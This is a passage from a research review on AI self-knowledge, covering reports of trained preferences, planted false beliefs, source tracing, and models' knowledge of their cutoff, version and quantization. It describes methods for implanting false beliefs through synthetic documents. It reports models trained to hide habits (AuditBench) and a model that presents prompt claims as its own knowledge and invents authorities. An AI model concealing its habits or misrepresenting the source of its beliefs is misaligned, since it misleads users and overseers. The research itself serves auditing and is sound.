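Setting the rank $r$ to 1 makes $B$ a single column of numbers and $A$ a single row, so the adapter can only push the layer's output along one fixed direction. With an adapter like this at one layer, 100% of answers about risk and 85% of answers about code security matched the trained habit, as did 66% and 56% of the answers for two secret words. Much larger adapters did about as well on risk and code security and slightly better on the secret words. Adding one fixed vector to the hidden states instead of using an adapter gave almost the same results.

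Adding a single vector can apparently produce both a habit and a description of it. But a vector that pushes the model towards everything to do with risk would also do this, without any self-examination, much as an injected bread vector makes a model more likely to say "bread". The fine-tuning also did not switch on a general ability to describe oneself. The vectors for risk and for insecure code pointed in nearly unrelated directions, and adding one of them produced the correct self-description for the other habit in only 10 to 22% of answers.

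### Randomly assigned preferences

A model that has to answer "risk" or "safety" has an even chance of being right. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked for much more detail. They invented 100 shoppers, such as Macbeth looking for a flat, and gave each one a different kind of purchase with five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each attribute $i$, they drew a weight $\omega_i$ at random between −100 and 100. The shopper always picked the option $o$ with the higher score

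$$U(o) = \sum_{i=1}^{5}\omega_i\,o_i,$$

where $o_i$ is the option's value on attribute $i$, rescaled so that attributes are comparable. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each shopper. The weights themselves never appeared in the training text.

They then used 5,000 new choices to estimate the weights each model had actually learned. In separate conversations, they asked the model how heavily it would weigh each attribute when choosing for that shopper. The model couldn't see its earlier choices, so it couldn't work out the weights from them.

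| Correlation between reported and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from the original model, before any fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports from the model fine-tuned on choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training on correct reports for other shoppers | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| New shoppers with no assigned weights, before training in self-report | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| New shoppers with no assigned weights, after training in self-report | 0.71 | 0.70 |

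Because the weights were random, the models couldn't have guessed them from common sense. Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones, so a guess based on most people's preference for high ceilings would be wrong as often as right. Fine-tuning didn't completely replace the models' ordinary tastes, so some common sense could have remained in both their choices and their reports. But the original models had the same common sense, and their reports barely matched the learned weights, as the first row of the table shows.

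The last two rows lack this protection. Any model can guess which cereal Jean Valjean would like, and Plunkett and colleagues didn't compare these reports with another model's guesses. Training did improve the reports, but it may not have improved the model's self-knowledge.

Even for the random weights, the models have an advantage only over outsiders who haven't seen the training data. Anyone with Macbeth's 50 choices could estimate the weights using ordinary statistics. Nobody asked the models why Macbeth disliked high ceilings, or whether another model would expect him to.

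### Whether the report depends on the preference

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) looked for the mechanism behind models' self-reports. They call a self-report *faithful* if it matches the model's behaviour, and *grounded* if the process behind the behaviour also causes the report.

They trained Qwen3-32B on the same kind of shopping choices and tested it during training. At checkpoint 1,000, its choices correlated at 0.82 with the assigned weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. By checkpoint 3,000, these figures had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although no training example asked for a report. Smaller Qwen3 models learned the choices about as well but never learned to report them. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, reports ended up negatively correlated with choices.

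Atkinson and colleagues then removed the trained adapters layer by layer to see where the preferences were stored. In the later checkpoint, the preferences were stored five or six layers earlier. The researchers suggest that a preference has to be available early enough for the model's existing machinery to put it into words. To test this, they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in Qwen3-14B, which had failed to report its preferences. Its reports became much more accurate.

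Atkinson and colleagues also estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choices and to reports, using 32 pairs of models that each learned one new shopper. In the faithful models, both tasks relied most on layer 38. In the unfaithful ones, reports relied most on layer 38 and choices on layer 49. The similarity between the contribution patterns for choices and reports averaged 0.34 in the faithful models and 0.08 in the unfaithful ones. This is evidence that accurate reports draw on the same stored preference as the choices. However, they had built every faithful model on checkpoint 3,000 and every unfaithful one on checkpoint 1,000, so the measure may partly reflect other differences between the checkpoints.

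### Reporting what fine-tuning changed

Models seldom mention habits like these without being asked. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a single adapter to make many fine-tuned versions of a model describe their habits. They gave each version a known habit, such as adding errors when asked to fix spelling, and trained the adapter on these versions paired with correct descriptions of their habits. On new habits of similar kinds, Qwen3 versions of every size described their habits correctly less than 10% of the time without the adapter. With it, the rate rose with model size, from 38% for the smallest model to 77% for one with 14 billion parameters.

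A harder test used AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden habits, such as opposing AI regulation, and were trained not to admit them. With ten guesses per attempt, an AI investigator that could use the adapter identified the habit in 59% of attempts, compared with 53% for the next-best tool.

In another experiment, a model described a hidden habit in 22 to 26% of answers when it acquired the habit after Shenoy and colleagues had trained the adapter, but in only 8 to 10% when the habit had been present all along. The adapter may therefore have learned what the starting model was like, and report changes from it more readily than habits that model already had.

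The habits in these studies were trained in deliberately, but fine-tuning also has side effects. For example, training on ordinary customer conversations can make a model more willing to help with dangerous requests. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 publicly available fine-tuned models and measured how each differed from its original in 13 categories of harmful request. They trained adapters to report whether a model had become safer or riskier, and this ability carried over to new models and new categories.

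Their best adapter received the original model's computation and the change due to fine-tuning as separate inputs. A model in ordinary use doesn't receive the two separately. If $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights and $\tau$ for the change, the fine-tuned model computes with the sum $\theta_0 + \tau$, and the two parts can't be recovered from the sum alone. The model could identify what fine-tuning changed only if training left some other trace.

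### How deeply models hold planted facts

The best-known method for planting facts in a model is *synthetic document fine-tuning*. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) first wrote a detailed description of a world in which a false claim is true, for example that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They had a language model turn this description into news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 such documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

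They tested the belief with more than direct questions. For instance, the model used the false temperature when asked to write software for a smart oven. They compared training on synthetic documents with asserting the claim in the prompt and with editing the weights directly. Claims in the prompt also influenced the model's work, but it often abandoned them when challenged. Direct edits rarely produced a coherent belief. Most beliefs from synthetic documents survived a four-turn debate with Claude, in which the fine-tuned model often argued back. Giving Qwen3-32B up to about 1,200 tokens to think made almost no difference.

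Plausibility mattered a lot. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used this law in physics problems but labeled it false when asked to find mistakes in a text. Because of this inconsistency, it counts as a partial belief at most.

Results from probes were also mixed. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements mostly classed the planted claims as true and the facts they had replaced as false. Slocum and colleagues then planted 20 false and 20 true facts in one smaller Llama model and trained probes to separate the false claims from the true ones. These probes caught most of the planted falsehoods, but missed three of the five about events before the model's training cutoff and all of those about later events. The correct detections don't prove that the model represented those claims as doubtful, because the synthetic documents contained more words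 expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, and the probes seem to have relied on traces of that wording.

### Picking out the planted belief

Slocum and colleagues also came close to testing whether a model can identify a belief as planted. They told the model that someone had just fine-tuned it on something false, without saying what, and told it to answer from common sense and first principles. Its acceptance of the planted claims dropped only slightly. However, a model might recognise a belief as recent and still consider it true, in which case the instruction wouldn't change its answers.

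A more direct test would check when the model learned something. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) ran nearly this test in *Fresh in memory*. They replaced the names of 16,000 famous people with meaningless strings of letters, then fine-tuned a small Llama model on facts about one group of people after another. After six stages, probes on the model's hidden states could distinguish names in the first stage from names in the last with over 90% accuracy, including names the probes hadn't been trained on.

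The researchers then took a model trained in two stages and trained it further to identify which stage a name came from. On names left out of this extra training, it was right 79.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Since the names were random, an outsider who hadn't seen the training data could only have guessed. The result is therefore one of the clearest cases of a model's output containing information about its own training that isn't in the question.

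The signal doesn't depend only on when the model learned something. It also changed when the model saw old material again or when one stage lasted longer. After 30 further rounds of training on all the material mixed together, the probes' accuracy fell to about 63%. When both stages covered the same people, the probes were only about 60% accurate at detecting which stage a particular question had appeared in. Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't know whether models can use the signal without special training. Even a model that could use it would learn only that a belief was recent or well practised, not that the belief was particular to that model, since a developer can teach a true and widely known fact last.

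Training can also make a model worse at reporting where a belief came from. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact in a "facts" tag in each prompt. They then put new false facts in the tag and counted the model as believing a fact only if it acted on it and never mentioned the prompt as the source. On simple questions, the model met this standard in 9% of cases before training, 65% after training on 100 facts, and 86% after training on 10,000.

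Before training, when the model went along with a claim in the tag, it almost always said where the claim came from. After training, it often presented the claim as its own knowledge, invented authorities to support it and dismissed the truth as outdated. It was wrong about the source, because the false belief depended on the prompt. When a user pushed back, the belief was also weaker than one planted by fine-tuning.

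Sutradhar and Roger checked the model's hidden states by translating them into the words they made more likely. Words such as "false" and "wrong" hardly appeared, so the model probably wasn't rejecting the claims internally. In a further stage, they rewarded the model for not naming the prompt. They note that this could have only taught it not to mention the source.

### Finding the source from outside

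To check a model's account of where it got a belief in ordinary training, researchers need another way to find the source. The simplest is to search the training text. OLMoTrace (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) takes about 4.5 seconds to search an open OLMo model's 4.6 trillion tokens of training data for exact matches with the model's reply. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, the tool found documents with the same wording.

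Liu and colleagues warn that a match shows that the words were in the training data, not that they caused the answer. Rewording can also hide the true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that renaming variables made OLMoTrace do poorly on longer stretches of code, because each new name broke up the match. Matching also requires access to the training data, which few developers publish in full.

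*Influence functions* aim at the cause. They estimate how much worse the model would predict a text $z'$ if training had left out an example $z$:

$$\mathcal{I}(z,z') = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta^*,z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta^*,z).$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ measures prediction error and $\theta^*$ is the trained weights. Each gradient $\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}$ gives the effect of small changes to the weights on the error for one text, and $H$ measures how the average error curves around $\theta^*$. The score is high if learning from $z$ also improves the prediction of $z'$. The formula assumes that training has reached a true minimum of the error, which rarely happens. $H$ is also far too large to compute exactly for a language model.

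Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked such estimates by retraining. They trained small models with and without the sentences that express a given fact, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, to confirm that the model had learned the fact from those sentences. They then tested whether influence functions identified those sentences. The highest-scoring examples were relevant on average but didn't always contain the fact. In earlier work they cite, on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55% of cases.

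Repetition makes it harder to trace a belief to particular training documents. If a thousand pages name a country's capital, removing any one of them changes almost nothing about what the model learns. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) tested attribution methods on invented facts, so that only the researchers' own documents could be the source, and found that the methods did worse when several documents stated the same fact or when similar documents acted as distractors.

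A third approach trains the model to name its own sources. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, continued the training of Qwen-2.5-7B on documents with their titles attached, then taught it to give a title with each answer. On questions about scientific papers, 2.4% of its citations named the right paper. This share rose to 32.6% when the researchers added generated exercises on what a given document contained or which document supported a given statement. GPT-4.1 answered 93% of these questions correctly but never cited the right paper, although the researchers couldn't restrict it to a list of real titles as they did with Qwen.

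In a separate test on invented documents, about 40% of the trained model's citations were right even where many other titles fitted the answer better, so it wasn't just guessing from titles. But a model may not have learned an answer from the document it correctly cites. Qwen's answers about the scientific papers were almost as accurate without the extra training on the documents (65.9%) as with it (66.6%). Evidently it could answer many of these questions before that training, and learned afterwards which paper to name.

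All three methods look for the source of an answer, but finding it doesn't show whether the answer is particular to one model. A model may not learn the capital of Poland without the sentences about Warsaw, but every competent developer's training text includes such sentences. To show that a belief is model-specific, a researcher would also have to check whether other developers' data contain the source or anything else that teaches the same thing.

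### A description that training also wrote

Fine-tuning a model to gamble could separately make it gamble more and make it more likely to say that it likes risk. Its report would then be accurate without depending on its gambling habit, just as someone who reads their blood type off a card is right without having examined their blood. Plunkett and colleagues raise this possibility about their own results, and Singh and colleagues repeat it.

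The delay that Atkinson and colleagues observed is the best evidence against the simplest version of this objection. Their model made accurate choices long before it gave accurate reports, so learning a preference doesn't automatically produce a description of it. Once the reports became accurate, they seemed to rely on much the same components as the choices. A stronger test would change a stored preference directly, without training on reports, and check whether the report changes too.

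The usual reply is that a stored description is still useful if it is true. A developer who wants to know whether fine-tuning has made a customer-service model less safe needs a correct answer, wherever the model got it.

But a stored description can go out of date. If later fine-tuning changes the habit but not the description, the model will confidently report how it used to behave. A developer can also train a model to give a false description or refuse to give a true one, as in AuditBench. A grounded report would at least reflect later changes to the habit, whereas someone has to check a stored description against the model's behaviour after every round of training.

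## Knowing its own version, training cutoff and abilities

A model's stored description of itself can go out of date, and it may never have included the model's version. Developers collect the pretraining text before they release the model, so mentions of "Claude" in that text almost always refer to an earlier Claude.

A model can learn its own name late in training if the developer puts the name in the examples. Otherwise, it usually gets the name from the system prompt. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that chat websites appear to tell the model who it is in hidden instructions. Connecting to the model through an API bypasses these instructions. When models were asked through an API about the wrong model family, to see whether they would correct the mistake, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave confused answers.

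A model can't work out its version from its *training cutoff*, the date its training text ends, because several versions can have the same cutoff. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and August 2025 for both Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Shankar (2026), in *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines*, explains that developers often build several releases on one pretrained model and train smaller models to imitate a larger one, so the large and small models of one generation may have learned from much the same text.

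### Family, tier and version

In *LLMs don't know who they are* (5 December 2026), Variengien reported how the latest Claude and OpenAI models answer "Which AI model do you think you are?" without a system prompt. The models could give several guesses, each with a probability. They identified their family correctly, but didn't know their tier (such as Haiku, Sonnet or Opus) or their version (such as Opus 5 or Opus 5.5). Variengien calls these "quick experimental results", and a different wording of the question might have drawn out more. But *Know Thyself?* (2025) had already found that earlier models generally knew their family and often didn't know their exact name.

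Outsiders can do much better at identifying a model. *Forty Questions* (2026) identifies models by comparing their one-word answers with the recorded answers of 94 models. It correctly identified all ten models tested under code names, although with so few models the true success rate could be as low as 69%. The ten included two Llama, two Mistral and two DeepSeek models, so the method had to distinguish between related models. In another test, with 31 questions asked four times each, it identified 14 models 100% of the time without a system prompt, and 91% of the time when a system prompt told them to be "Ava, a friendly assistant".

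Even a model that could predict all of its own one-word answers couldn't name itself without such records, and its training text can't contain records of models released after that text was collected.

### Estimates of its own ability

Variengien also asked models to estimate their score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI uses to compare models' overall ability. Recent models guessed too low. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5, from the smallest tier, gave similar estimates, although Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, lists Fable 5.2 as one of the two models at the top of the index. A general tendency to be modest would not explain this similarity, because it would lower both estimates but keep the stronger model ahead.

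Variengien then gave models web access and let them write code to test their own abilities, but the models barely changed their estimates. Most of the changes came when a model found its training cutoff and inferred that it must have been released after that date. The inference is sensible, but anyone who knew the cutoff could make it, so it isn't evidence of privileged access.

The models may also have lacked a basis for comparing themselves with others. The index measures ability relative to other models, and solving a hard problem does not show a model how many others can solve it. A simpler test would show two models each other's attempts, then ask them which is more likely to solve a given set of problems.

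Earlier models were overconfident about single programming tasks, which is the opposite of underestimating overall ability. The results don't conflict, because the models and questions differed, but they are a reason not to assume that a model has a single measure of confidence that it looks up whenever someone asks about its abilities.

### Knowing which past facts it knows

A model that misjudges what it has learned can seem better at forecasting than it is. Investors often test a forecasting method with a *backtest*, in which they run it on past periods and compare its forecasts with what happened. A language model that learned January 2021's share prices in training can recall them instead of forecasting them. One possible safeguard is to ask the model which outcomes it already knows.

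Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested this safeguard on 2,226 dated facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026. The facts were monthly economic figures, month-end share prices and the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. For inflation in June 2023, for example, the options were 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% and 3.4%. Each model answered four versions of every question:

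- In the first version, the model simply picked a value.
- In the "recall" version, each value appeared twice, once with a claim to know it and once as a guess.
- The "predict" version asked for a prediction, and the model again had to choose whether it already knew the outcome.
- The dated version added an instruction such as "Assume that today is May 31, 2023".

A model could often be right by repeating the previous month's figure, so the researchers measured knowledge only on the numerical facts for which this would give a wrong answer, plus the interest-rate decisions. Because the Federal Reserve left rates unchanged in 78% of months, the researchers gave rises, cuts and no change equal weight. Guessing on these 1,340 facts would score about 27%.

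Some correct answers are still luck. If a model knows a share $k$ of the facts and guesses the rest, its accuracy is $a = k + 0.27(1-k)$, which gives

$$k = \frac{a - 0.27}{0.73}.$$

The third column of this table applies the formula to the measured accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Share known, allowing for luck | Share it claims to know | Accuracy when it claims to know | Accuracy when it says it doesn't |
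|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 67% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 37% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 32% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 22% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 14% | 69% | 40% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 12% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

The first three models claim too little and the other three far too much, so no single correction would make their claims reliable. (The claims cover all 2,226 facts, which makes the comparison approximate.)

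All four large models were more accurate on facts they claimed to know, even among facts from the same period. But the claims varied with the type of fact. GPT-5 claimed to know only 5% of share prices, though it picked the right price 59% of the time, while its claims about interest-rate decisions were much closer to its accuracy. An outsider could also use the type of fact to guess what a model knows. Qian and colleagues didn't test whether one model's claims predict another model's accuracy just as well, so the claims may reflect what models in general know.

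A model with a vague memory can also honestly answer "I do not know". GPT-5 gave that answer for Intel's closing price in January 2021, but picked the correct price, $55.51. A model that remembers only that Intel traded in the mid-fifties could do the same, because the options were about one typical monthly price change apart. In a backtest, however, even a vague memory counts as remembering the outcome.

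Even when a test excludes every fact that GPT-5 claims to know, it correctly answers 75% of the remaining questions about the period before its knowledge cutoff, compared with 33% for the period after. If an investor used such a test to judge GPT-5, most of its apparent skill would be memory.

Telling the model to answer as of a past date doesn't help either, because the instruction changed how the models labelled their answers much more than it changed the answers. The share of outcomes that GPT-5 labelled as known fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. GPT-4o and Llama changed in the same way. DeepSeek's share rose from 37% to 46%, again with almost no change in accuracy.

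Qian and colleagues recommend measuring when a model's knowledge ends and testing it only on later periods. *Lookahead Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two other remedies. One removes names and other identifying details from the text so that the model can't connect it with what it learned. The other uses models trained only on text from before the test period. Qian and colleagues tried 11 small models of the second kind, but they scored close to chance even on facts from before their cutoffs. Testing whether the method can produce a competent forecaster will require larger models.

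### Estimating a cutoff from outside

To find where a model's knowledge ends, researchers ask about events in order of date and look for a fall in accuracy. Qian and colleagues set a threshold halfway between the accuracy of guessing, $C$, and the model's accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020, $B$:

$$T = C + \tfrac{1}{2}(B - C).$$

They take the last quarter in which accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above $T$. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) instead asked 1,713 questions about news events since 2021 and used an algorithm that detects sudden drops in answer quality. Their results appear below with the developers' dates and the models' own.

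| Model | Model's own answer | Developer's date | Estimate from news | Estimate from financial facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | October 2024 | September 2024 | – | July–September 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | July 2024 | None published | – | July–September 2024 |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 | January–March 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | October 2023 | April–June 2021 |
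| Grok-4 | November 2023 | November 2024 | November 2024 | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | September 2021 | Mid-2024 | September 2023 | – |

The first four models answered well, but a model can give a correct date without drawing on knowledge of its own memory. Meta's standard prompt format for Llama 3.3 includes the December 2023 date, so Llama may have repeated it. Grok-4's answer was a year too early. GPT-OSS-120B's answer, September 2021, was two years earlier than the estimate from news and almost three years earlier than OpenAI's date. OpenAI gave September 2021 as the cutoff for the first version of GPT-4, and public text from the following years mentions it often.

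The outside estimates disagree too. Llama's knowledge of the news seems to extend more than two years past its knowledge of exact financial figures. A major news story appears in more places than the price of oil in a particular month. The estimates also depend on the threshold. When Qian and colleagues lowered theirs, the gap between when GPT-4o's knowledge ended and when it stopped claiming to know grew from one quarter to six quarters.

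A model may not have a single cutoff to report. Pęzik and colleagues found two drops for Claude Sonnet 4, in February 2023 and December 2024, and suggest that the developer added only limited newer text after an initial round of training. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) asked two small OLMo models about 18 facts that change over time. Some answers were current as of the models' cutoff in about 2023, others were years out of date, and others were invented.

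The training cutoffs that developers publish can also be misleading. Shankar gave models multiple-choice quizzes on daily events and estimated each model's cutoff as the midpoint of the fall in its accuracy. The estimate for GPT-5.4 matched OpenAI's date. But Claude Opus 5, whose published cutoff is May 2026, seemed to know no more than models with a January 2026 cutoff, even about new versions of software packages.

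When Shankar asked models for today's date, their answers were fairly well correlated with these estimates, so models have some sense of when their training text ends. The test left out recent OpenAI models because the API adds the real date to every request. Models could infer the end date from dates in the text, without any record of the training. The answers could also be wrong despite the correlation, which would be just as strong if every answer were a year too early.

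### Estimating size from obscure facts

Outsiders can also estimate a model's size from what it knows. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) starts from the idea that a model can work out the answer to a mathematics problem but has to store the year an obscure museum was founded. Storing a year between 1500 and 2025 takes about $\log_2 525 \approx 9$ bits. Earlier research estimates that models store two to four bits of factual knowledge per *parameter* (one of the numbers that make up the weights), so each such fact needs a few parameters.

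Li asked 93 open models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, about facts at seven levels of obscurity. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of parameters, which let Li estimate a closed model's size from its accuracy. When Li left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from the others, 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two of the true size. The 90% range for a new estimate is about a factor of three in either direction, or 100 to 900 billion parameters for a model estimated at 300 billion. The method underestimates the size of models that often refuse to answer.

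A quiz gives only a coarse estimate of a model's size, but it would easily distinguish a model with 8 billion parameters from one with 400 billion. Outsiders can therefore use a quiz to rank models that differ this much, whereas Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5 could not distinguish themselves from each other when rating their own abilities. However, size and ability aren't the same thing, and nobody has compared quizzes with self-ratings on the same models.

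False beliefs specific to one model can also help to identify it. Li measured how often two models give the same wrong answer to questions about rare facts, and used this to distinguish models that share weights or a training history from models trained separately. For example, two models that give the same wrong founding year for an obscure museum are probably related.

### Whether self-descriptions come from public text

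Variengien suggests that models' views of themselves may come more from public evidence about earlier AI systems than from their own behaviour. This would explain why recent models underestimate themselves, since the text they learned from describes weaker models. It would also explain why Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates, if they learned from similar text. GPT-OSS-120B's answer of September 2021 fits especially well, because that is the training cutoff of a famous predecessor rather than its own. *Know Thyself?* adds evidence from a task in which models guessed which model had written a text. Most guesses were GPT or Claude, and the models seem to have judged by reputation, since their reasoning often associated those families with advanced models and good writing.

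The instructions and format around a conversation may also affect what a model says about itself. Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, tested eight open models of up to 9 billion parameters with and without the *chat template*, the markers that separate a user's messages from the model's. With the template, the same weights produced more disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" and fewer phrases like "I feel". Maczan didn't ask about ability, but a model's low estimate of its own ability could likewise come from the modest assistant role that a template brings out rather than from what the model has read about AI.

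Evidence also suggests that training on behaviour can directly shape how a model describes itself. Models fine-tuned to gamble described themselves as risk-seeking, and models fine-tuned on shoppers' choices reported the preferences behind those choices, which were randomly assigned and not described in any text. Variengien finds it striking that models trained on huge numbers of difficult tasks seem to retain no comparable knowledge of their abilities. One possible reason is that a preference for risk appears in the same kind of choice every time, while judging overall ability requires summarising many different tasks and comparing the results with those of other models.

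The easiest test would be to tell a second model only the first model's family and training cutoff, and ask it to estimate the first model's score. If its estimates were as accurate as the first model's own, the self-estimates would contain no detectable private information. That would fit the public-text explanation but wouldn't prove it.

Snapshots of a model from different stages of training would provide stronger evidence. Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without adding any public text about AI. If the model's estimate of its ability stayed the same while its ability rose, that would support Variengien's explanation. If the estimate rose too, and nothing in the training examples described the model's progress, that would cast doubt on it.

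Researchers could also change the text without changing the model's ability. They could fine-tune some copies of a model on invented articles that describe its family as much stronger than it is, and other copies on articles that describe it as much weaker, then check that all the copies still performed equally well. If the copies' estimates of their own abilities followed the articles, this would show that text can determine a model's view of itself. To find out whether it normally does, researchers would have to train a model from the start without text about AI systems, then compare its estimates with those of an otherwise identical model.

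## Knowing the hardware and numerical precision it runs on

A developer can teach a model its version name, but whoever runs the model chooses the hardware and numerical precision after training. The same weights may run in 32 bits on a server and in 4 bits on a laptop, and the prompt normally doesn't mention the hardware or the precision. As with temperature, the model can't have memorised the current setting, so it would have to work it out from its own text or computation.

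### Why the same weights give different answers

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines, illustrates rounding with decimal numbers that keep only three significant digits. The sum of 1230 and 23.4 is 1253.4, which is rounded to 1250. Because of this rounding, the order of additions can change the result. For example, (1230 + 4) + 4 gives 1230, since each 4 is lost in rounding, but 1230 + (4 + 4) gives 1240.

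Chips split long sums into parts, and how they split them depends partly on the *batch size*, the number of requests they process together. The answer one user gets can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines gave a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, which should always give the same text. The model produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". After the researchers changed the software so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, all 1,000 responses were identical.

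Small numerical differences can grow when a model reasons at length. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran models at temperature 0 on 12 set-ups that differed in chip type, number of chips and batch size. One 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the set-ups in bfloat16, and zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The competition has 30 problems, so 9 points is about three problems. In one example, two runs diverged where the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in the first run, but "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65% in the second.

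Quantization rounds a model's weights. The simplest method takes a group of weights, spaces $2^b$ values evenly from the smallest weight to the largest, and rounds each weight to the nearest of these values, so that each can be stored in $b$ bits. If the group runs from −1 to 1, a weight of 0.25 becomes 0.247 with 8 bits, 0.2 with 4 bits and 0.333 with 2 bits. Methods such as GPTQ and AWQ use sample text to reduce the effect of rounding on the model's output.

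Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, measured how many answers each kind of change affects. They gave the same 2,400 questions to two models that choose from fixed options.

| What changed | Answers changed, 9 billion parameters | Answers changed, 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing except a restart of the server | 0–0.83% | 0–0.92% |
| Software, batch size or the routine for one type of layer | 0.25–0.42% | 0.54–0.67% |
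| Quantization to 8 bits | 0.88–2.12% | 1.04–1.62% |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 5.79% | 3.50–5.67% |

Most of these changes don't show up in overall accuracy. On a larger set of 31,275 questions, one 4-bit version of the bigger model got only six fewer right than the original, even though 436 of its answers were worse.

An answer that changes only with the number format is model-specific at the level of precision. Any test of whether a model can identify such answers would have to separate them from answers that change when someone restarts the server, which hardly count as beliefs because they aren't stable.

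### Asking a model whether it is quantized

Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) named *Anosognosia in LLMs* after a neurological condition in which patients don't recognise their own impairment. They quantized four Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, to 8 and 4 bits. They asked each version whether it had an anomaly, whether it was quantized and how many bits its weights had, using 240 variants of the questions.

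The 8-bit versions answered much like the 16-bit originals. At 4 bits, Qwen3-8B said more often that it was quantized, but Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B hardly changed, and the answers varied widely with the quantization method. Izawa and colleagues think the 4-bit changes reflect general damage to the models rather than self-knowledge. Showing a model one of its own replies didn't help either.

The replies contain little information about the model's numerical format. The researchers collected replies from the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions, ran them through the 16-bit original, and trained a probe on its hidden states to identify which version had written each one. The probe was right just under 40% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

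When all three versions read the same prompt, a probe on the last token's hidden state could tell them apart only at chance before the first quantized layer, but with almost 100% accuracy right after it. Accuracy fell in the last third of the layers but stayed above 80%. As with factual recall, the models contain information that they don't report, but here the signal is far stronger. A model could therefore have a large advantage over an outsider, who can learn almost nothing about the format from a single reply.

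#### What training added

Izawa and colleagues first fine-tuned the unquantized models to recognise the format from text. When the models were given one reply at a time, accuracy rose only from 33% to about 38%. When they were given replies from all three versions side by side, they picked out the 4-bit reply over 85% of the time but still confused the other two. Severe quantization evidently leaves differences that show up when replies are compared but are hard to recognise in a single reply.

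They then trained the models to use their hidden states, adapting the introspection adapters that Shenoy and colleagues had used to study hidden habits. They used one adapter for the 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit versions. All three versions received the same text, so each could find the right answer only from its internal state. After training, the models named their bit-width correctly for every wording of the question, including 20 wordings held back from training.

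The researchers had trained the adapter on GPTQ with groups of 128 weights, and the ability did not extend to other ways of quantizing. Models quantized to 8 bits by other methods always answered "16-bit", and accuracy dropped sharply even for GPTQ with groups of 64 or 256. Adding AWQ to the training didn't make the ability general. The trained models also became more likely to call themselves quantized or abnormal when running at 16 bits.

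Izawa and colleagues conclude that the adapter learned to match particular rounding patterns to labels. Each quantized version is one fixed set of weights, so the task was close to telling three individual models apart, which the adapter could do without detecting anything that quantized models have in common. The researchers switched off step-by-step reasoning throughout, and a model that reasons about its state might do better.

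### Adding a sense of precision

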